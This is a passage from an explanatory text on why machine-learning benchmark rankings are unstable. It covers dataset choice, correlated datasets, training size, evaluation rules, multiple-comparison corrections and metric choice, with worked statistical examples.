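Klüttermann and colleagues directly compared the causes of instability in one field, anomaly detection. They ranked seven methods: k-nearest neighbours, local outlier factor, isolation forest, histogram-based scores, principal component analysis, a clustering method called CBLOF and an ensemble called SEAN. The data came from OddBench, a collection of 690 datasets, and they used at most 5,000 training and 5,000 test rows from each. Every ranking used 100 randomly chosen datasets, except when they were studying the number of datasets.

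The researchers varied four choices: the datasets, the configurations, the seeds and the metric, which was one of two common ones. For each choice, they simulated 100 random versions of the study and left the other choices fixed. They then measured the instability of the resulting rankings as

instability = average over detectors of (standard deviation of the detector's rank across versions)

An instability of 0 would mean that no detector's rank ever changed.

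Across 1,016 versions of the study, five of the seven detectors each came first more than 10% of the time. The histogram method came first once and CBLOF never did. Klüttermann and colleagues report that at most eight randomly chosen versions were enough to find one that put a given competitive detector on top. Eight is probably a typical number and not a guarantee, since a detector that leads in 10% of versions has a 57% chance of leading in at least one of eight. An inventor who tries a few reasonable study designs and publishes the most favourable one can therefore often report a win, though not for every detector.

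The choice of datasets and configurations caused most of the instability. The metric had a smaller but noticeable effect, and seeds had almost none. Adding datasets made the rankings steadier, but the gains levelled off as the other causes came to account for more of the remaining instability, as the C²/K term in the formula predicts. The advice to use at least 200 datasets comes from the curve of total instability against the number of datasets, which falls to about 0.2 at 200.

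An instability of 0.2 is still large for these detectors. Their average ranks ran from 3.37 for k-nearest neighbours to 4.88 for CBLOF, so adjacent detectors in the ranking were only about 0.25 apart. If the instability figure applies to each detector's average rank and the errors follow a bell curve, a study with the instability of 0.34 that the researchers highlight would put two typical adjacent detectors in the right order about 70% of the time. At 0.2, it would do so about 80% of the time. The top and bottom detectors would almost never trade places in either case.

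The order of the causes may not carry over to other fields. All seven detectors are light and fast, and several, such as k-nearest neighbours, involve no randomness, so seeds could have had little effect. Neural networks depend more on seeds and have more settings to choose, and Klüttermann and colleagues expect configurations to matter even more for them. However, the study used ten random configurations per detector. Tuning would remove the worst of these and probably some of the instability, although people looking for anomalies often have no labelled examples to tune on. The study also tested only two metrics, so it can't show how much the choice among all reasonable metrics matters.

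### Related datasets count for less

Many datasets are related because people make several from one source, for example by turning a problem with ten categories into ten yes-or-no problems. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) counts 775 datasets in papers on unbalanced data, which come from only 491 source families.

Suppose N datasets fall into families of m, and the gaps between two learners on datasets in the same family have a correlation of c. If each gap has variance v², the variance of the mean gap is v² × (1 + (m − 1)c)/N instead of v²/N. The collection is therefore worth

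effective number of datasets = N / (1 + (m − 1)c)

If c is 0, this is simply N. If c is 1, it is N/m, the number of families.

If 40 datasets form 8 families of 5, with a correlation of 0.5 within each family, the effective number is 40/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 13. For a pair of learners with a gap-to-noise ratio of 0.2, the chance of the correct order is 77%, compared with 90% for 40 unrelated datasets. Adding five more versions to every family doubles the collection to 80 datasets but raises the effective number only to 14.5. With these 8 families, it can never exceed 8/0.5, or 16. The same arithmetic applies to repeated runs that share one tuning search.

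*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), which tests how well language models recommend repairs for industrial equipment, shows how large the correction can be. It draws about 45 questions from each rule in a set, and a model's answers to questions from the same rule had a correlation of about 0.90. Correcting for this means dividing the number of questions by about 40, which leaves the equivalent of roughly 130 independent questions. The margin of error for an accuracy of 75% grows from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points, so the benchmark can't separate three leading models that scored within a point of one another.

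When two learners are compared, c is the correlation between gaps in their scores. It can be lower than the correlation between the scores themselves, because difficulty that affects both learners equally cancels out in the gap. In *DiagnosticIQ*, treating the questions as independent made the p-values for the closest pairs of models about three times too small. Researchers can avoid estimating c by averaging the gaps within each family and treating the family averages as the sample.

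### The mix of datasets

A collection of unrelated datasets can still give a misleading order if it has the wrong mix. Suppose one learner is 2 points better than another on tables with short text and 4 points worse on tables with long text. If a share q of the tables have long text, its mean lead is

2 × (1 − q) − 4q = 2 − 6q

The lead is 0.8 points when a fifth of the tables have long text and −0.4 when two-fifths do, so the ranking reverses. Adding datasets in the same proportions makes each result more certain but doesn't bring the two closer, because each is correct for a different population of datasets.

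The text tables of *STRABLE* come close to this example. For each of six text features, *STRABLE* ranks the pipelines on the third of the tables with the lowest values and on the third with the highest, then computes Kendall's tau between the two rankings. Tau was only 0.09 for the average number of words per cell and 0.15 for the number of different values in a text column. Chance can't explain values this low, because two random sets of 36 tables would have a tau of about 0.83, going by the square-root rule and the measured 0.86 for sets of 54. A tau of 0.09 means that the two rankings are almost unrelated, not reversed, although the paper says these features almost entirely overturn the ranking.

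The likely reason is that most of the tables contain short entries such as names and categories, and simply counting sequences of characters captures what matters in them. Large language models are better at extracting information from long text. Only five of the 108 tables consist mainly of free text, and pipelines with large language models enter the top ten on those five. The overall ranking therefore applies mostly to short text, and a company whose tables hold customer complaints or medical notes should give it little weight.

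The field of application mattered less. The researchers ranked the pipelines on the tables from each of eight fields and compared each ranking with the full one. A ranking from few tables can differ from the full one just by chance, so they also drew 200 random sets of the same size for comparison. Only food fell below the range for random sets, with a tau of 0.27 on six tables, and education was on the border. The food result could still be luck, since the chance that at least one of eight fields falls below its range is almost one in five. But the food tables contain product reviews with an unusually varied vocabulary, which fits the result for long text. When the researchers changed how they prepared the data, such as whether they filled in missing values or left them to the learner, the new rankings had a tau of 0.7 or more with the original.

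The order can also change between general collections of datasets that weren't designed to differ. In *TabReliBench*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested tabular foundation models, which are neural networks already trained on many tables that need no further training on a new one. They ranked the models on 160 classification and 81 regression datasets and compared the order with TabArena's. Mostly the same models led both rankings, but several of them traded places. Zhao and colleagues suggest that developers may have fitted their models too closely to TabArena, though they note that the datasets and testing procedures also differ.

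They also split the variation in the scores into parts due to the datasets, the models and the interaction between the two. Most of it came from the datasets, because all the models do well on easy datasets and badly on hard ones, and this part cancels when models are compared on the same datasets. The average differences between the models were small, so the order at the top is sensitive to the interaction, and therefore to which datasets are in the collection.

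### Training-set size

Learners that need many examples improve as the training set grows and can overtake those that do well with few. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, studied this for neural networks that predict a range of outcomes instead of a single value. One of their six methods, Monte Carlo dropout, runs a single network many times with random parts of it switched off. Another, called a deep ensemble, trains several networks from different starting weights and combines their predictions. For each training size, the researchers drew 50 random training sets from a dataset, trained every method on each one and scored how well the predicted ranges fitted the test rows. They then calculated the probability that dropout has the better average score:

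| Training rows | Yacht | Energy | Concrete | Kin8nm | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 13% | 98% | 91% | 99% | 1% |
| 50 | 1% | 100% | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 0% | 94% | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | – | 2% | 45% | 100% | 100% |
| 500 | – | – | 95% | 100% | 100% |

On the synthetic data, the ensemble is better with 30 rows and dropout with 50 or more. On data about the energy efficiency of buildings, dropout is better with 50 rows and the ensemble with 200. On the concrete data, neither method has a clear lead at any size.

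The average scores on the synthetic data show the reversal, although Zhan and colleagues write that it is invisible there. With 30 rows, the average error is 0.240 for dropout and 0.223 for the ensemble. With 50 rows, it is 0.192 for dropout and 0.206 for the ensemble. The averages don't show the uncertainty, however. With 50 rows, dropout is almost certainly better on average, but a new experiment with one training set would show this only 72% of the time.

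Probabilities close to 0% or 100% look more decisive than they are, because the 50 draws are far from independent. The energy dataset has 538 training rows, so random sets of 200 overlap heavily, and the result applies to these rows more than to buildings in general. The networks were also small, and the researchers tested only regression. Even so, rankings that change with the amount of data are a problem for benchmarks that cap dataset size to save computing, because a ranking from tables cut to 5,000 rows may not hold for someone who has a million.

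### The rules of the evaluation

In some fields, researchers also have to choose what counts as a correct answer. One such task is to work out which genes switch which others on or off, using measurements of gene activity in single cells. Nobody knows the full list of true links, so researchers check the predictions against one of several reference databases. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Instability Across Evaluation Protocol Axes in Gene Regulatory Network Benchmarking*, took existing results for six methods on three tissues and counted how often two methods changed order when one rule of the evaluation changed:

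| What changed | Comparisons that reversed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The reference database | 34 of 106 | 32% |
| The tissue | 26 of 135 | 19% |
| Which pairs of genes the methods had to judge | 22 of 135 | 16% |
| How gene names were matched | 0 of 165 | 0% |

Two unrelated rankings would order about half the pairs of methods differently. A reversal rate of 32% corresponds to a Kendall's tau of about 0.36, and a rate of 16% to about 0.67. The reference database probably matters most because the databases record different kinds of evidence, such as published experiments or physical contact between proteins, and a method may find one kind better than another. Matching the gene names differently greatly increased the share of predictions that could be checked but never changed the order of the methods.

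The percentages are less precise than they appear from the counts. Six methods form 15 pairs, and the 135 comparisons come from testing each pair under nine different changes. Two nearly tied methods can therefore reverse order several times. Kendiukhov's 95% interval for the 16% figure, from 11% to 23%, was calculated as if the comparisons were independent, so it is probably too narrow. The reference databases were also compared on only one tissue.

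Dehghani and colleagues named this problem in their 2021 paper *The Benchmark Lottery*. Gusev and Zaytsev cite the paper to show that when many models are compared, even modest changes to the set of tasks can change the winner. Kendiukhov cites it for the broader argument that rankings often reflect incidental choices in the experiment more than real differences in ability.

### Choosing a few datasets to stand for many

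If the mix of datasets matters so much, a researcher who can use only a few might do better to choose them carefully than to draw them at random. The five time-series datasets that nearly reproduced the ranking from all 112 were chosen this way. Gusev and Zaytsev describe each dataset by a list of numbers, such as statistics about its typical curves. They spread out their choices by starting with the dataset farthest from the average and repeatedly adding the one farthest from all those already chosen. The procedure doesn't use the learners' scores, so a researcher can apply it before running anything.

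Selection methods improve on random choice by less than the headline result suggests. Averaged over subsets of 2 to 20 datasets from the time-series collection, rankings from random subsets had a Spearman correlation of 0.92 with the full ranking, compared with 0.95 for the best selection method. For language tasks, selection raised the correlation from 0.93 to 0.96. For recommender systems, the correlation was 0.83 with random subsets and 0.82 with the best selection method.

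It also takes more datasets to reach a high correlation reliably than to reach one on average. For time series, the typical selection method needed 5 datasets for an average correlation of 0.90, but 11 to keep the lower end of the 95% range above 0.90. For recommender systems, no method met that stricter standard with 20 datasets or fewer.

A subset of datasets that preserves the overall order of models fairly well can still misplace the best one. Gusev and Zaytsev also report the mean reciprocal rank, which is high when the best model stays at or near the top. On language tasks, the selection method with the best correlation averaged only 0.44 on this measure, while random subsets averaged 0.64.

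Choosing datasets by their descriptions works only if the descriptions reflect what makes models rank differently on them. Gusev and Zaytsev tested this with simulated data. Choosing datasets with widely differing descriptions reduced the average error in the models' positions by 47% compared with random choice when the descriptions closely matched the hidden causes of the rankings, but by only 6% when they were mostly noise.

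For ordinary tables, the usual descriptions of a dataset may be little help in predicting how models will rank on it. Zhao and colleagues described their classification datasets with 62 features, including size, missing values and how strongly the columns relate to the outcome. From these they could partly predict how well the foundation models would do on average on a new dataset, but they could barely predict which model would do better than the others. Using a more flexible prediction method or a different set of models didn't help. A researcher who picks tables by such features will get a varied collection, but the resulting ranking may be no closer to the ranking on all the datasets than one from a random subset of the same size.

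## What does correcting for many comparisons do to a small study?

Many papers not only rank learners but also say that one is "significantly better" than another, meaning that a gap this large would be unlikely if the two were equally good. A study of many learners can make dozens of these claims, and some will be false by chance. Corrections for this problem have existed for decades, but they all make real differences harder to find, and with few datasets they can make it impossible to find any.

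### How false findings add up

There are k(k − 1)/2 pairs among k learners, so five learners make 10 pairs, ten make 45 and twenty make 190. A test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists. If ten learners were equally good, testing all 45 pairs would give 2.25 false findings on average.

The family-wise error rate is the chance of at least one false finding in the whole study. For 45 independent tests at the 5% level, it would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁵, or about 90%. But tests that share a learner are not independent, because a learner that happens to suit these datasets looks good in all nine of its pairs. If the noise follows a bell curve and is the same for every learner, the rate for ten equally good learners is about 63%, so most such studies would report a significant difference where none exists.

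### Testing one pair

To compare two learners, Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which works as follows:

1. Subtract one learner's score from the other's on each dataset.
2. Rank the gaps by size, ignoring their signs, so that the smallest gap gets rank 1. Tied gaps share the average of their ranks.
3. For each learner, add up the ranks of the gaps in its favour. Ranks of zero gaps count half for each side.
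4. Take the smaller sum and work out how often chance would give one at least as small if every gap could equally well have had the opposite sign.

In the invented table of the first section, Forest's lead over Boosting was −1, −1, −1, −1, +2 and +9 points. The Wilcoxon test ranks these gaps by size. The four one-point gaps share ranks 1 to 4, so each gets 2.5, and the gaps of 2 and 9 points get 5 and 6. Forest's ranks sum to 11 and Boosting's to 10, which is as even as these ranks allow, so the p-value is 1. On the same data, the test on the mean gap gave 0.84, and a t-test, which assumes the gaps follow a bell curve, gives 0.51. The Wilcoxon test gives the highest p-value because it counts the 9-point gap only as the largest of the six, however large it is.

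Demšar prefers the Wilcoxon test to the t-test partly for that reason, and partly because a handful of datasets is too few to check whether the gaps follow a bell curve. In 1,000 simulated studies of ten datasets each, the Wilcoxon test also found differences more often than the t-test for almost every pair of learners. It does assume that the gaps are spread symmetrically around their centre. In Demšar's example, which compares two versions of the C4.5 decision tree on 14 datasets, the rank sums are 93 for the tuned version and 12 for the other. With that many datasets, a difference is significant at the 5% level if the smaller of the two sums is 21 or less, so tuning made a significant difference.

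At least six datasets are needed for the test to give a significant result at the 5% level, even for a single pair of learners. The strongest possible result is that one learner wins on every dataset. With N datasets there are 2^N equally likely patterns of wins and losses, and one learner wins every time in two of them, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2^N. With five datasets this is 0.0625, which is above 0.05.

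The sign test, which only counts wins, has the same limit. Demšar's table of critical values for this test lists five wins out of five as significant at 5% in a two-sided test, but its values are correct only for a one-sided test, in which the researcher predicts beforehand which learner will win.

### Testing all the learners together

The Friedman test asks whether there are any differences at all among k learners. It starts from their average ranks. If all learners were equally good, each would have an average rank near the middle, (k + 1)/2, and the test measures how far the actual ones spread from it:

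Friedman statistic = 12N / (k(k + 1)) × [sum of the squared average ranks − k(k + 1)²/4]

The average ranks in the invented table are 2.17, 1.83, 2.50 and 3.50. Their squares add up to 26.56, so the statistic is 72/20 × (26.56 − 25), or 5.6. With four learners it has to exceed about 7.8 to be significant at the 5% level, so the six datasets don't show that any of the four learners differ.

A significant Friedman test doesn't say which learners differ. The usual follow-up is the Nemenyi test, which calls two learners different if their average ranks are further apart than the critical difference:

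critical difference = q × √(k(k + 1) / (6N))

The multiplier q grows with the number of learners because there are more pairs to correct for. At the 5% level, Demšar's table gives 2.728 for five learners and 3.164 for ten.

| Learners | Largest possible gap in average rank | Critical difference, 10 datasets | 50 datasets | 100 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 1.93 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 9 | 4.28 | 1.92 | 1.35 |

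With ten datasets, the average ranks of two learners must differ by almost half the length of the ranking before the test can separate them. With 100 datasets, the critical difference for the previous section's seven anomaly detectors is 0.90, small enough to separate the best from the worst, whose average ranks were 1.5 apart. Separating neighbours 0.25 apart would take about 1,300 datasets.

The two tests can also give different results. Demšar compared four versions of C4.5 on 14 datasets, and the Friedman test showed a significant difference among them. The average ranks ran from 1.96 to 3.14, but this gap of 1.18 was smaller than the critical difference of 1.25, so the Nemenyi test found no significant difference between any two versions. In such a case, one can conclude only that some of the versions differ, not which ones.

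### Ten learners on ten datasets

The Nemenyi test has a correction built into q, but researchers who run a separate test on each pair have to add one. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, so with 45 pairs each p-value has to be at most 0.05/45, or about 0.0011. By the union bound, the chance of any false finding is then at most the sum of the 45 thresholds, which is 5%.

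Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee and never finds fewer significant differences. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/45, the second with 0.05/44, the third with 0.05/43, and so on. Once a p-value exceeds its threshold, that pair and all the remaining ones count as not significant.

Suppose that a study compares ten learners on ten datasets with the Wilcoxon test. The smallest possible p-value is 2/1,024, or 0.00195, which is larger than the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0011. Even if one learner beats another on all ten datasets, the difference is not significant under Bonferroni's correction. It isn't significant under Holm's either, since Holm's first threshold is the same. The researcher can therefore know before running any experiments that no pair will be significant, even if the ten learners finish in the same order on every dataset.

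The Nemenyi test would find significant differences in that extreme case. If the order never changes, the average ranks are the whole numbers from 1 to 10, and the 15 pairs that are at least five places apart exceed the critical difference of 4.28. The Wilcoxon test uses only the results of the two learners being compared, whereas the Nemenyi test also uses how many others finished between them. But this means that its result for a pair depends on which other learners took part, a problem discussed in the next section. For this reason, Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, advise against it and recommend the Wilcoxon or sign test for each pair, with a correction for multiple comparisons. That is reasonable for examples like theirs, which have 20 and 54 datasets, but with ten learners and ten datasets, no pair can reach significance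 this way.

With one more dataset, making 11, a significant result becomes possible, because a learner that beats its rival on every dataset gets a p-value of 0.00098, just under the threshold. The minimum number of datasets rises slowly with the number of learners, to 13 for twenty learners and 22 for the 445 pipelines of STRABLE. Even at these minimums, a significant result may be very unlikely. With 11 datasets, a learner must win on all of them. A learner with a gap-to-noise ratio of 0.4 over its rival wins on about 66% of datasets, and on all 11 about 1% of the time. Even with a ratio of 1, far larger than most in this field, it wins on all 11 only 15% of the time.

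### What the correction costs in datasets

Statistical power is the chance that a test finds a difference of a given size when the difference is real. The usual planning formula, which earlier gave 197 datasets for a ratio of 0.2, extends to corrected tests if we replace the 5% by the Bonferroni threshold:

| Comparisons | Threshold for each p-value | Fewest datasets on which a clean sweep is significant | Datasets for 80% power, ratio 0.4 | Datasets for 80% power, ratio 0.2 |
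|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | 0.05 | 6 | 50 | 197 |
| Ten learners, each against one control | 0.0056 | 9 | 82 | 327 |
| Five learners, all 10 pairs | 0.005 | 9 | 84 | 333 |
| Ten learners, all 45 pairs | 0.0011 | 11 | 106 | 421 |

Correcting for 45 pairs roughly doubles the number of datasets needed, but halving the ratio quadruples it. A study that compares methods with similar performance on ten datasets therefore has little chance of detecting a difference, even without the correction. With a ratio of 0.2, ten datasets give a power of about 10% for a single uncorrected test and 0.4% with the correction.

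### Testing fewer pairs

The simplest remedy is to run fewer tests. A paper that proposes a new learner usually only has to compare it with the existing ones. With ten learners, that takes nine tests instead of 45, which raises the threshold for each test to 0.0056. On ten datasets, the new learner can then lose to a competitor on one and still be significantly better, provided that loss is the smallest of the ten differences.

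In Demšar's example with four versions of C4.5, the Nemenyi test found no significant difference within any of the six pairs. When only the three tuned versions were compared with the untuned one, using the same 56 scores, a Bonferroni correction found one significant difference and Holm's procedure found two. Those two had p-values of 0.016 and 0.019, against Holm thresholds of 0.017 and 0.025, so the first passed narrowly.

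Correcting for fewer comparisons is valid only if the researcher chooses the control before seeing the results. Someone who sees the results and then chooses to compare against the winner has in effect searched all 45 pairs. The study also can't support claims about pairs that don't include the control. Reviews that compare only existing methods often have no natural control.

### Using logic to find more

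For studies that do need to compare every pair, García and Herrera (2008) describe stronger procedures in *An Extension on “Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets”*. These procedures use the logical connections between pairs. For example, if learner A differs from learner B, a third learner C can't be equal to both.

Five learners form ten pairs. After finding one real difference, Holm's procedure divides the 5% significance level by nine, because it allows for all nine remaining pairs to be equal. Shaffer's procedure divides it by six, because once two learners differ, at most six pairs can be equal, which happens when four learners are equal and the fifth differs. The Bergmann-Hommel procedure goes further and checks every way the learners could fall into groups of equals.

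García and Herrera compared five classifiers on 30 datasets:

| Procedure | Significant pairs out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Nemenyi | 4 |
| Holm | 5 |
| Shaffer | 6 |
| Bergmann-Hommel | 8 |
| No correction | 8 |

Here the strongest procedure found every pair that was significant without a correction, so no significant results were lost. But it is complex. It requires checking 51 patterns for five learners and 21,146 for nine, and García and Herrera call it the hardest procedure to understand. They advise against the Nemenyi test and strongly encourage using Shaffer's.

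None of these procedures helps with ten learners on ten datasets if the p-values come from the Wilcoxon test. They all compare the smallest p-value with 0.05/45, because all ten learners could still be equal until a first difference is found. The logical relations between the hypotheses loosen the threshold only in later steps.

### Accepting some false findings

Another option is to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of findings that are false. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/45, the second with 0.05 × 2/45, and so on. It finds the last p-value that meets its threshold and counts that pair and every pair before it as significant.

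With this procedure, the ten-by-ten study can find significant differences. A single clean sweep still isn't significant, but if there are two, both pairs are, because their p-values of 0.00195 are below the second threshold of 0.0022. If the ten learners finish in the same order on every dataset, all 45 pairs are significant. The guarantee is weaker, though, because if a study reports 20 differences, about one of them should be expected to be false, and the procedure doesn't identify which. Demšar considered it less suitable for comparing learners because the researcher has to decide what rate of false differences is acceptable.

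The guarantee also depends on how the tests are related, and pairs that share learners may not meet its conditions. The Benjamini-Yekutieli version holds for any kind of dependence, but it divides the thresholds for 45 pairs by about 4.4, so the ten-by-ten study would need eight clean sweeps. The methods can differ considerably in practice. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) compared the acceptance rate for each of 146 topics at a machine-learning conference with the overall rate. Without a correction, 59 topics differed significantly, although about seven would be expected by chance. Benjamini-Hochberg kept 49 of them, Benjamini-Yekutieli 31 and Holm 19.

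### Requiring a win on every dataset

A researcher can also test two learners separately on each dataset, using the test rows, and claim an improvement only if every one of these tests is significant. This needs no correction for the number of datasets. If the new learner is truly no better on even one of them, it passes that dataset's test at most 5% of the time, and one failure sinks the whole claim. (A study that does this for several pairs still has to correct for the number of pairs.)

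If each test has 80% power, a learner that really is better on all of ten datasets meets this requirement only 11% of the time. Adding datasets lowers that chance, whereas it raises the chance of success when testing an average. Few learners are better on every dataset. Random forest beat logistic regression on 69% of 243 datasets, which is a convincing advantage on average but would not meet the requirement. A learner that does meet it has been shown to be better only on the datasets in the study, so the result is more useful to the bank with six loan portfolios than to someone choosing a learner for new problems.

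### What a non-significant result means

Researchers sometimes write that two learners "perform equally well" because a test found no significant difference. But a test with 10% power misses nine out of ten real differences, so a non-significant result is almost no evidence that the learners perform equally well. When the Nemenyi test couldn't place one of the C4.5 versions in either of two groups at the 10% significance level, Demšar wrote that the data were "not sufficient to reach any conclusion".

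To show that two learners are nearly equal, a researcher has to rule out large gaps in both directions. For Forest and Boosting, the 95% confidence interval for the true mean lead, calculated with the t-distribution, runs from −3.1 to 5.4 points. The data are compatible with equality, but also with a 5-point lead, which would matter to most users. Suppose the gap has a standard deviation of 5 points across datasets and a difference of less than 1 point is unimportant. Even if the observed mean gap is exactly zero, the researcher needs about 96 datasets for the interval to fit between −1 and 1.

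Correction makes this misreading more tempting because it produces more non-significant results. Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023) point out in *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* that someone who wants to report that a new method is not significantly worse than the best existing one only has to add enough other methods to the study.

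### Why significant results in small studies exaggerate

Low power also distorts the findings that reach significance. Suppose again that Forest's true lead is 1 point and that the gap has a standard deviation of 5 points. With ten datasets, the standard error is 1.58 points, and the observed lead must be about 1.96 times that, or 3.1 points, to be significant. Every significant result therefore overstates the size of the true lead at least threefold. About one in twenty of them has the wrong sign, so that Boosting appears to be the better learner.

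With a Bonferroni correction for 45 pairs, the observed lead has to reach about 5.2 points to be significant, more than five times the true lead. The correction makes false findings rarer but further exaggerates the estimates of real differences that remain significant. A large significant gap in a study of ten datasets will probably shrink when somebody repeats the comparison on more data. With 200 datasets, a lead of 0.7 points is enough for significance in a single test, so significant results fall both above and below the true value.

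### How often papers test and correct

Practice differs widely between fields. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* examined 71 studies of learning from unbalanced data, where one category is much rarer than the other. Of these, 52 used a significance test, but only 27 corrected for multiple comparisons. Another 19 tested pairs of methods without any correction, even though they compared the new method with a median of six competitors. The other six studies used a Bayesian test or stopped after a test like Friedman's.

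Testing has become much more common in that field. The share of studies without a test fell from 64% before 2010 to 17% since 2021. According to the audit, testing spread because Demšar's paper gave a complete recipe, a software package implemented it, and reviewers came to expect it. But testing doesn't seem to have made authors more modest. Of 69 studies that propose a method, 68 rank it as the best overall.

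Significance testing is much rarer in other fields. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, reviewed 347 papers from a leading 2023 medical imaging conference. More than 80% claimed that their method outperformed others, but only 13% of the papers on classifying images and 10% of those on outlining structures in them tested for significance. The researchers estimated the probability that the top method in each paper was not really better than the second. This probability was above 5% in 86% of the classification papers and above 30% in 58% of them.

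These estimates rely on typical values for how often two models get the same images right, since most papers don't report this. They also account for the number of test images, usually about 500, but not the number of datasets. A paper could pass this check and still provide no evidence about how the models perform on images from another hospital.

Significance testing may be declining in language research. *Tacet* (2026) summarizes two earlier audits. Dror and colleagues found that 63 of 180 papers checked significance and that 36 named their test and used a correct one. Marie and colleagues examined 769 machine translation papers from 2010 to 2020 and found that the rate of testing had fallen sharply since 2016.

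Even large studies may skip the correction. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) uses tests at the 5% level to compare 27,723 results from 885 papers, and states that it does not correct for multiple comparisons. When neither of two results has a reported standard deviation, it treats any difference between them as significant. Its counts of significant differences are therefore best read as a rough description of the literature.

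### Whether to correct at all

Some critics think that correction does more harm than good. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues object that whether two methods differ significantly can depend on which other methods are in the study. One of their examples compares five methods for classifying time series on 108 datasets. MultiROCKET beats H-InceptionTime on 60 datasets and loses on 36, with a p-value of 0.0149. This is the seventh smallest p-value among the ten pairs, so Holm's procedure requires it to be below 0.0125, and the difference is not significant. If the study had left out ROCKET and InceptionTime, the same p-value would be the largest of three and would only have to be below 0.05, so the difference would be significant even though the results for the two methods were unchanged.

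They also took a fixed group of four methods and added every set of four others from a list of 19. Across these 3,876 studies, Holm's procedure gave four different patterns of significant differences within the original group. A researcher could choose the added methods to get the pattern they prefer. They add that a full correction would have to include every variant that the researchers tried and discarded while developing their method, which is hardly practical. They would rather control the risk of error for each pair than for the study as a whole.

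Other objections apply to significance tests in general. Two learners almost never have exactly the same mean performance, so with enough datasets nearly every comparison becomes significant, however small the gap. A p-value also depends on what the researcher planned. Suppose a new learner wins on nine datasets and loses on the tenth. If the plan was to use ten datasets, the one-sided p-value is 11/1,024, or 0.011. If the plan was to continue until the first loss, it is 1/512, or 0.002, for the same ten results.

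Critics of this kind often propose a confidence curve instead. For every possible value of the true gap, the curve shows the p-value from testing that value instead of zero. It peaks at the observed gap and falls on both sides, and the values where it is above 0.05 form the 95% confidence interval. For Forest and Boosting, the curve peaks at 1.17 points. Its height is 0.51 at both zero and 2.33 points, so the data fit a lead of 2.33 points as well as no lead. A reader who sees this is unlikely to conclude that the two learners are equal. The width of the curve also shows how uncertain the gap is with only six datasets, which "not significant" alone does not show.

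But curves and intervals don't remove the problem of many comparisons. Of 45 intervals at the 95% level, an average of 2.25 will miss the true gap, and the most impressive of the 45 is more likely than the others to be one of them. Demšar disagrees with Benavoli and colleagues about which test to use after Friedman's, but they all insist on a correction. Without one, a comparison of ten equally good learners would produce at least one significant difference more often than not, and the paper would probably report one that favored the learner its authors hoped would win.

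Much of the disagreement comes from readers having different purposes. A reader who already wanted to know whether MultiROCKET beats H-InceptionTime can use the p-value of 0.0149 uncorrected, since the other methods are irrelevant to that question, but a reader who hears about the pair only because it stood out among many needs the correction. A paper can serve both readers by reporting the gap, its interval and the uncorrected p-value for every pair, along with the number of pairs. Anyone can then apply Bonferroni's correction by multiplying the p-value by that number.

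## How do the metric and the way of combining scores change the order?

To turn predictions into a ranking, a researcher chooses a metric and a rule for combining the scores from all the datasets into one order. In the first section's invented table, where the metric was always accuracy, changing the rule put a different learner first, and changing the metric can also do this.

### How two metrics disagree

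Suppose two classifiers, Bold and Cautious, answer the same ten yes-or-no questions and attach a probability to each answer. Bold gives each of its answers a probability of 99% and gets nine right. Cautious gets eight right, and gives the correct answer a probability of 80% on those eight and 40% on the two it gets wrong. Bold has the higher accuracy, 90% against 80%.

Log loss scores the probabilities. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, averaged over the questions, and lower is better. Bold's loss is only 0.01 on each question it gets right but 4.61 on the one it gets wrong, where it gave the correct answer a probability of 1%, so its average is 0.47. Cautious has a loss of 0.22 on eight questions and 0.92 on two, an average of 0.36, so it ranks above Bold on log loss. Someone who acts only on the yes or no should prefer Bold, while an insurer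 who sets prices from the probabilities should prefer Cautious.

Metrics can also rank classifiers differently when one outcome is rare. Among 1,000 payments of which 50 are fraudulent, a classifier that never raises an alarm has an accuracy of 95%. Another that catches 40 of the frauds and raises 100 false alarms has an accuracy of 89%. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on fraudulent and honest payments, is 85% for the second classifier and 50% for the first. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) treats such differences as a predictable result of a dataset's composition.

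Two other common metrics are the F1 score and ROC-AUC. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases that the classifier correctly identifies. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so it depends only on how the classifier orders the cases.

### How much the metric matters in practice

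*When Do Neural Nets Outperform Boosted Trees on Tabular Data?* (McElfresh, Khandagale and colleagues, 2023), the study behind the TabZilla benchmark, shows both small and large effects. It ranked 19 learners on 98 datasets by four metrics. The top two were always CatBoost, a program for boosted trees, and an early version of the foundation model TabPFN that used at most 3,000 training rows.

| Metric | Average rank of CatBoost | Average rank of TabPFN | Pairs of learners in a different order than under accuracy | Kendall's tau with the accuracy ranking |
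|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 5.50 | 5.89 | – | – |
| F1 | 5.77 | 5.97 | 1 of 171 | 0.99 |
| ROC-AUC | 5.64 | 4.87 | 13 of 171 | 0.85 |
| Log loss | 4.92 | 4.49 | 27 of 171 | 0.68 |

Replacing accuracy with F1 hardly changes the ranking here, but replacing it with log loss changes the winner and reverses about one pair of methods in six, which corresponds to a tau of 0.68. Burzer and colleagues found the same tau between rankings from two separate sets of 14 datasets. More datasets would bring those two rankings closer together, but accuracy and log loss would still measure different things.

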